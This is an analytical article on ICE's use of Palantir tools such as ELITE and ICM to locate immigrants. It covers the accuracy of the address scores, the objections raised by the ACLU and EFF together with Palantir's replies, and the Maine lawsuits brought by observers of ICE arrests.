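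The AI label came from commentators, and Biometric Update was using it within weeks of the order. Hubbard (2025) called the platform "a New AI System" in the headline of an August 2025 article for the American Immigration Council, *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir*, and Fortune (2026) later called it "an AI platform". Feng and Stanley were more careful, writing "possibly using AI".

The label has some basis, since ELITE came out of the same contract and contains language models. Loftus calls ELITE itself "AI-driven", which goes further than the evidence. AI has only been shown to read some of the addresses, and ordinary database work could account for most of the app's usefulness to ICE.

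### Twenty million people on a phone

Five ICE officials told Loftus that ELITE comes standard on every ICE deportation officer's phone. In May 2026 a senior official, Matthew Elliston, discussed the results at the Border Security Expo, which Del Valle also covered. 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* bases its account of his remarks on what four attendees said, two of whom work for a Quaker organization's corporate accountability campaign.

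Elliston said agents had 20 million potential targets on their iPhones. After using the list to find one person's house, they can see whether someone of lower priority lives next door and arrest that person too. According to Elliston, Palantir gives ICE access to 30 to 40 datasets, and investigative work that once took hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes. ICE's success rate in locating targets had risen from around 27 percent to just under 80 percent.

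Twenty million is nearly twice the estimate of 11 million undocumented people that Del Valle cited in 2025. Either ICE is using a much higher estimate, or the list includes duplicates or other people, such as legal residents and people who have left the country.

Feng and Stanley offer a possible explanation. They write that, according to ICE agents' testimony, ELITE counts people with an "immigration nexus", meaning anyone who has ever dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalized citizens. But in 404 Media's account of JB's testimony, a similar phrase refers to the owners of cars whose plates officers had checked, not to the people on ELITE's map, so it remains unclear who the 20 million are.

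Elliston's percentages also warrant caution. At the same event, Elliston claimed that Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, had a mismatch rate of 0 percent over 200,000 uses. 404 Media had reported months earlier that the app misidentified one woman twice.

Besides using software, ICE pays private companies to find people through "skip tracing", a debt-collection term for tracking down people who have moved. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets* (April 2026) summarizes an analysis by Hubbard. ICE sends each contractor as many as 50,000 names a month. The companies search public records and commercial databases, increasingly with AI, and may take time-stamped photographs of homes and workplaces. Hubbard calls the arrangement "a massive AI-assisted surveillance system" aimed at more than a million immigrants.

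Sending someone to check an address should catch some of the software's mistakes, but ICE rewards speed by paying bonuses to companies that verify a location within one or two weeks. One contractor, BI Inc., belongs to GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centers and can profit when ICE detains the people BI finds. Neither ICE nor the companies have disclosed how they check the information or correct errors.

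### How often is the address wrong?

For illustration, if agents visited 10,000 addresses that each had a true 80 percent chance of being right, about 2,000 visits would go to the wrong place.

No one outside the government and its contractors can do this calculation for ELITE, because the error rates are not public. It would also require the number of visits agents make at each score, since they may skip addresses with low scores. A score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80 percent chance that the person lives there. To test that, someone would have to check how many people really lived at a large number of addresses with scores near 80, then do the same for other scores. JB, an officer, described ELITE as giving "a probability" and said there was no such thing as 100 percent, but that description doesn't show how accurate the scores are.

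Elliston's figure of just under 80 percent can't supply the missing information, because the attendees didn't report how success was defined or how many attempts were made. A failure might mean that agents knocked on a stranger's door, that the person was out at work, or that ICE never found an address and sent no one.

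## What do civil-liberties groups object to, and how do ICE and Palantir answer?

Many objections to ICE's software would apply even if every address in it were correct. The most common is about where the addresses came from. People who enroll in Medicaid give the government an address so they can see a doctor. In January 2026, on the day 404 Media described ELITE, EFF objected that the tool used such records to help ICE find people to arrest.

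### Is Palantir building a master database?

Feng and Stanley, writing for the ACLU, make a broader argument. ICM takes in data from the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the system that monitors foreign students, among others. A search can return someone's schooling, relatives, phone records and biometric traits. They argue that combining data this way makes it easier for insiders or hackers to misuse, and that Congress tried to limit this sort of consolidation in the Privacy Act of 1974.

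In its March 2026 letter to EFF, Palantir denied working on "any master database project to unify databases across federal departments". It said each customer has a separate installation of its software, and that any sharing between departments is subject to agreements and government oversight.

EFF calls the denial a "red herring" because it never accused Palantir of building one central database. It objects that an ICE agent can search many databases through a single interface, which for the agent may be little different from searching one central database.

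EFF has the stronger argument. ELITE already puts addresses from several sources on one map without needing a master database. Palantir's denial also covers only databases that span federal departments, so it doesn't address the "Icehouse", the planned single store for all of ICE's own law-enforcement data.

### "A data processor, not a data controller"

Palantir also answers that it does not control the data it processes. The New York Times reported on the company's work across federal agencies in May 2025. A few days later, *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that Palantir had pointed to its 2020 blog post, which says "We act as a data processor, not a data controller". Palantir makes the same claim in its privacy statement.

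The terms "controller" and "processor" come from European data-protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. An employer that decides whom to pay is a controller, and the payroll company that sends out the wages is a processor. On this view, ICE decides which records to load, which officers may see them and whom to arrest.

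Palantir told NPR that customers control their own data and manage access to it, and that its employees use the data only to help integrate and analyze it. The court record is mostly consistent with that account in the case of the Medicaid file that ICE wrongly received in January 2026 and then passed to Palantir. ICE, rather than Palantir, chose to share the file, and NPR reported that a redacted transcript appears to show ICE staff asking the company to delete it.

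But a processor that follows its customer's instructions does not protect people when the customer has no right to the data. The states suing over the file asked how the government had made sure that Palantir and other contractors purged it. Officials replied that the file was no longer in the Teams chat where they had shared it. Deleting it from the chat does not delete downloaded copies, so the main evidence for the purge is Palantir's own statement.

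The distinction also leaves out Palantir's role in building the ELITE map on which ICE officers decide where to draw a shape. The NYU center argues that Palantir's own human rights policy commits it to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which require a company to look for harm in how others use its products. Calling itself a processor therefore reasonably answers the charge that Palantir is spying on people for its own purposes, but does little to answer the charge that it built the means for ICE to spy on them.

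EFF also objects that Palantir has named no specific legal basis for using Medicaid data in this way. Judge Chhabria's December 2025 ruling allowed ICE to receive some of that data, and the Justice Department has since asked him to widen the order, potentially to all immigrants without some form of permanent status. At a hearing in April, he warned that if the government could not be careful with the information, it could not use it. EFF's stronger argument is that legality isn't enough, since Palantir itself calls its legal duties only "the floor" for assessing risk.

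### Mistakes and due process

Feng and Stanley write that the public knows little about how ICE's tools select people, whether the algorithms are biased, or whether they are compatible with due process. Hubbard, of the American Immigration Council, has raised a similar concern that the contractors who trace people for ICE don't disclose how they correct errors.

Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights legal group, has sued ICE and DHS under the Freedom of Information Act. According to 404 Media, it wants the Palantir contracts, training material for ImmigrationOS, and unredacted messages between ICE and the company. It also wants ICE's communications about the systems with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Wired had reported that DOGE was working on a "master database" of immigrants.

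In response to concerns about errors, DHS says officers check ELITE's addresses before acting. Palantir adds that the combined data helps officers see whether a court has paused someone's removal, or whether the person has a legal status that rules it out. Critics rarely address this argument, which is the best one for combining records, because an officer with one outdated file is more likely to arrest the wrong person. The agents who came for Mahmoud Khalil apparently thought he had a student visa, and a complete file would have shown his green card. But they still arrested him after his wife showed them the card, so better data helps only if officers are willing to change course because of it. Palantir's letter also describes no way for people to see or correct what the software shows about them.

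ICE justified buying the tools mainly by saying it needed to find gang members, violent criminals and people who had overstayed visas. Palantir's examples of ELITE's targets are people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. EFF counters with press reports that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people who had neither a criminal history nor a removal order. The share of all arrests involving people with neither must be at least that high, because the figure excludes people who were not Latino and people arrested indoors.

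The figure is hard to reconcile with Palantir's examples. It conflicts less with ICE's stated case, because ICE listed people who overstay visas as a priority from the start, and many of them have no criminal record or removal order. The figure also doesn't show that ELITE led agents to these people, since agents can make a street arrest without looking anyone up.

EFF also says Palantir's description directly conflicts with a passage in the ELITE guide that tells officers to turn off filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". This claim goes a little too far, because a Special Operations dataset is a group that ICE's leadership has already chosen. Turning off the filters shows everyone in that group, not everyone in the neighborhood. The officer's testimony about looking for densely populated areas is much better evidence for EFF's point.

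### Who checks the officers?

Federal law requires agencies to publish a privacy impact assessment, which explains what personal data a system holds and how the agency protects it. DHS published one for ICM, but Loftus reported in The Intercept in September 2026 that the department never published one for ELITE. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief of staff to the deputy secretary of Homeland Security, said the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse and protecting privacy.

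ICE was adding more than 12,000 employees in an expedited hiring surge. A deportation officer hired in that surge said ELITE was one of the first applications new officers received, and they could open it "without full background clearance". Five ICE officials in different parts of the country told Loftus that officers without completed checks were still working in their areas, including some hired nearly a year earlier. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus. DHS may think an older assessment covers ELITE, but it did not offer that defense.

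ICE has had trouble controlling access to Palantir software before. Biometric Update quotes a 2020 email saying that FALCON, the older Palantir tool, had "no automatic deprovisioning triggers", so people who had left could keep their accounts indefinitely. ICM did suspend accounts when a user's background check expired, so ICE had a working example of tying access to vetting years before it gave ELITE to new recruits.

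Palantir answers worries about misuse by pointing to what it calls an "indelible audit log", a permanent record of everything users do on its platform. The company concedes that customers can misuse any software, but says the logs let investigators find out when they have. Such a log is useful because it would record, for example, an officer looking up a former girlfriend in ELITE.

But someone has to read the log, and the customer decides who gets an account. The log also can't record what happens outside the software, such as ICE sending a Medicaid file over Teams. EFF objects that authoritarian governments have often kept thorough records of their own abuses. It had asked Palantir what reports of misuse the company had received, what it changed as a result, and how quickly, but Palantir's letter gives no examples.

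Members of Congress also raised the scanning of observers' and protesters' faces in Minnesota, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026) published in April. Biometric Update counted 11 requests in the letter, including one for a list of every database and application that DHS uses for immigration enforcement and the name of any company that built them. The lawmakers gave DHS until April 24 to reply.

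### The observers in Maine

One morning in January 2026, Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist in Portland, Maine, pulled over for a few minutes to watch masked federal agents from at least ten feet away. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS phoned Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams, whose car Pantos had been driving. He said people who did that sort of thing were "getting added to a domestic terrorist watch list". In March, the couple drove home from Quebec in Pantos's car, and a border officer asked Williams to describe her own car, which was not there. DHS declined to comment on the couple's story, which NPR reported in *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026).

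Pantos and Williams joined Hilton v. Mullin, a proposed class action in federal court. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had filed it in February for two other observers, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) sets out the central claim that the government violates the First Amendment by collecting and keeping personal information about people because they watched its agents.

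DHS's lawyers first told the court that statements by a few officers were "contrary to DHS policy" and that a search of federal records had found no data on Fagan or Hilton. Mother Jones (2026) reported that DHS had emailed the policy to ICE's Boston office only hours before submitting that email to the court. On March 23, Judge John Woodcock denied emergency relief. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* reports that the plaintiffs had not shown that the agents were following a practice directed by DHS leadership, and that the judge had no evidence of a database of protesters.

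The plaintiffs then obtained documents and testimony from the government and asked for an injunction on October 2. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) describes what they found. An agent identified as J.C. had given Williams a classification in an investigative database, but the label is blacked out in the public version. According to the motion, that record led to the questioning at the border. J.C. tried and failed to create a similar record on Hilton. DHS's March statement about Hilton and Fagan may therefore have been accurate, even though a record on Williams already existed.

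According to McKay, citing Wired, the lawsuit alleges that J.C. created ICM profiles on six people, while the government counts eight. J.C. allegedly tagged two of them "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor" and sent their photos to a CBP officer for facial recognition. The agent also ran one plaintiff's license plate through Accurint, a LexisNexis database.

A DHS spokesperson called the claim "meritless" and said the suit rested on "the lie that there is a database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS". That response does not address the allegation about ICM. In an April letter to Congress, Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, denied that there was a "separate, standalone database" of people officers had encountered but not arrested. He also wrote that ICE treats any information from those encounters as "an official government record". Scarlet Kim, an ACLU lawyer representing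 observers in two other cities, pointed out to NPR that Lyons had not denied that ICE put the information in existing databases.

ICE would not need a separate list of protesters if agents could tag them in its ordinary case files. Citizens can be expected to appear in ICM because HSI investigates crimes, including those committed by citizens. Feng and Stanley quote an ICM funding document that makes this point. The dispute is over whether watching an arrest justifies opening a record. Lyons wrote that ICE collects information on people it reasonably believes are involved in breaking federal law, but Kim said senior officials, including Lyons, had treated filming agents as a potential crime.

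The government also argues in its motion to dismiss that these were isolated incidents that did not amount to unconstitutional retaliation. The best evidence against this claim concerns a different tactic, leading observers to their own houses. When one team reported on observers it was dealing with, the operation's command center replied "Take em home", which the plaintiffs read as approval of the tactic. A witness whom DHS chose to testify on its behalf said agents who do this are acting "within their scope", and that threatening someone with a domestic-terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. This makes it hard to blame the intimidation on a few rogue officers. There is less evidence that the ICM entries were also a general practice, since the plaintiffs could look into only two of the 24 teams that ICE sent to Maine.

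Palantir had told EFF in March that it was not involved in any database of protesters and did not know of one. That can be true even if J.C. did everything the plaintiffs allege, because ICE could have put the entries in ICM without telling the company.

The plaintiffs want the court to order Williams's records archived in ICM and TECS, a federal border-screening database, and to stop agents from threatening observers or leading them home. In late November 2026, Protect Democracy's page on the case listed no ruling on the injunction. Much of the evidence is still secret, and the Portland Press Herald asked the court on October 23 to unseal it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026).

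On July 24, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three legal observers made a national version of the claim in a second lawsuit, suing DHS over an alleged "secret Protester Surveillance Policy" (EPIC, 2026).

### How much of this is Palantir's responsibility?

Palantir complains that its critics blame it for everything immigration agents do. It has no contract with CBP, for instance, and EFF accepts this. This matters in Maine because CBP officers were involved in both the facial recognition and the border stop. In 2025, Palantir's internal wiki mentioned "ongoing exploratory discussions" with CBP, according to 404 Media, and the company says it would consider working for the agency.

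Amnesty International wrote to Palantir and Babel Street in July 2025 about the surveillance of migrants and pro-Palestinian students. Amnesty International (2025) says Palantir replied within two weeks and Babel Street did not reply. Feng and Stanley report that Amnesty has since said Palantir has a responsibility under UN human rights principles to "immediately cease" its work on the deportation program.

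Feng and Stanley hold the Trump administration mainly responsible, but they consider a supplier more culpable if it drives the government's demand, builds custom tools, has expertise that few others have, or tailors its work to the administration's particular goals and tactics. They add that nobody would blame Microsoft if CBP used an Excel spreadsheet in an abusive operation.

ELITE is clearly a custom tool. On expertise, the evidence counts against Palantir, because ICE justified not holding a competition by calling it the only company able to do the job. Whether Palantir drove the demand is less clear. It expanded its contract after a three-week sprint at ICE's Innovation Lab, but on its wiki it attributes the sprint to the urgency of ICE's needs. Palantir also says negotiations for the contract began under Biden, which suggests that the work was not designed for Trump, but ICE cited Trump's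 executive orders to justify the final order.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that the software protects civil liberties by ensuring "that the state and its agents can see only what ought to be seen". Good software can do this by hiding records from officers who don't need them. But Palantir says its customers manage access to their data, and ICE has not limited access in the way Karp describes. It showed ELITE to recruits who had not passed a background check.

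Palantir also argues that responsible companies should work with institutions that face hard problems. It says it regularly turns down work and held more than 15 long discussions with outside groups in the first months of 2026. EFF replies that the letter doesn't explain how often Palantir reviews its ICE contracts, who reviews them, or what would make the company stop. EFF says former employees have raised similar concerns. Feng and Stanley mention doubts among current staff, which are the subject of Del Valle's post.

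### Limits on ICE, or an end to the contracts?

The critics disagree about the remedy. EFF wants Palantir to end its ICE contract. Demand Progress, a campaign group, is petitioning Congress to block ICE from using the company's tools. The NYU center says combining government data "is not inherently problematic" and asks for human rights assessments, audits of how customers use the software, and contracts that Palantir can terminate if customers misuse it.

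Others want rules that would apply no matter who supplied the software. Feng and Stanley point to a bill that would stop law enforcement from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not. The Maine plaintiffs are suing the government, not Palantir, and the orders they request would bind agents whichever database they used.

Ending the contracts would probably hurt ICE in the short run, because RAVEn, its own replacement for FALCON, turned out badly. But ICE would keep the records, and it could eventually pay another company to search them. Legal limits would last longer, if ICE complied with them. In the Medicaid case, a federal judge had set such limits, but ICE still ended up with the same prohibited file twice.
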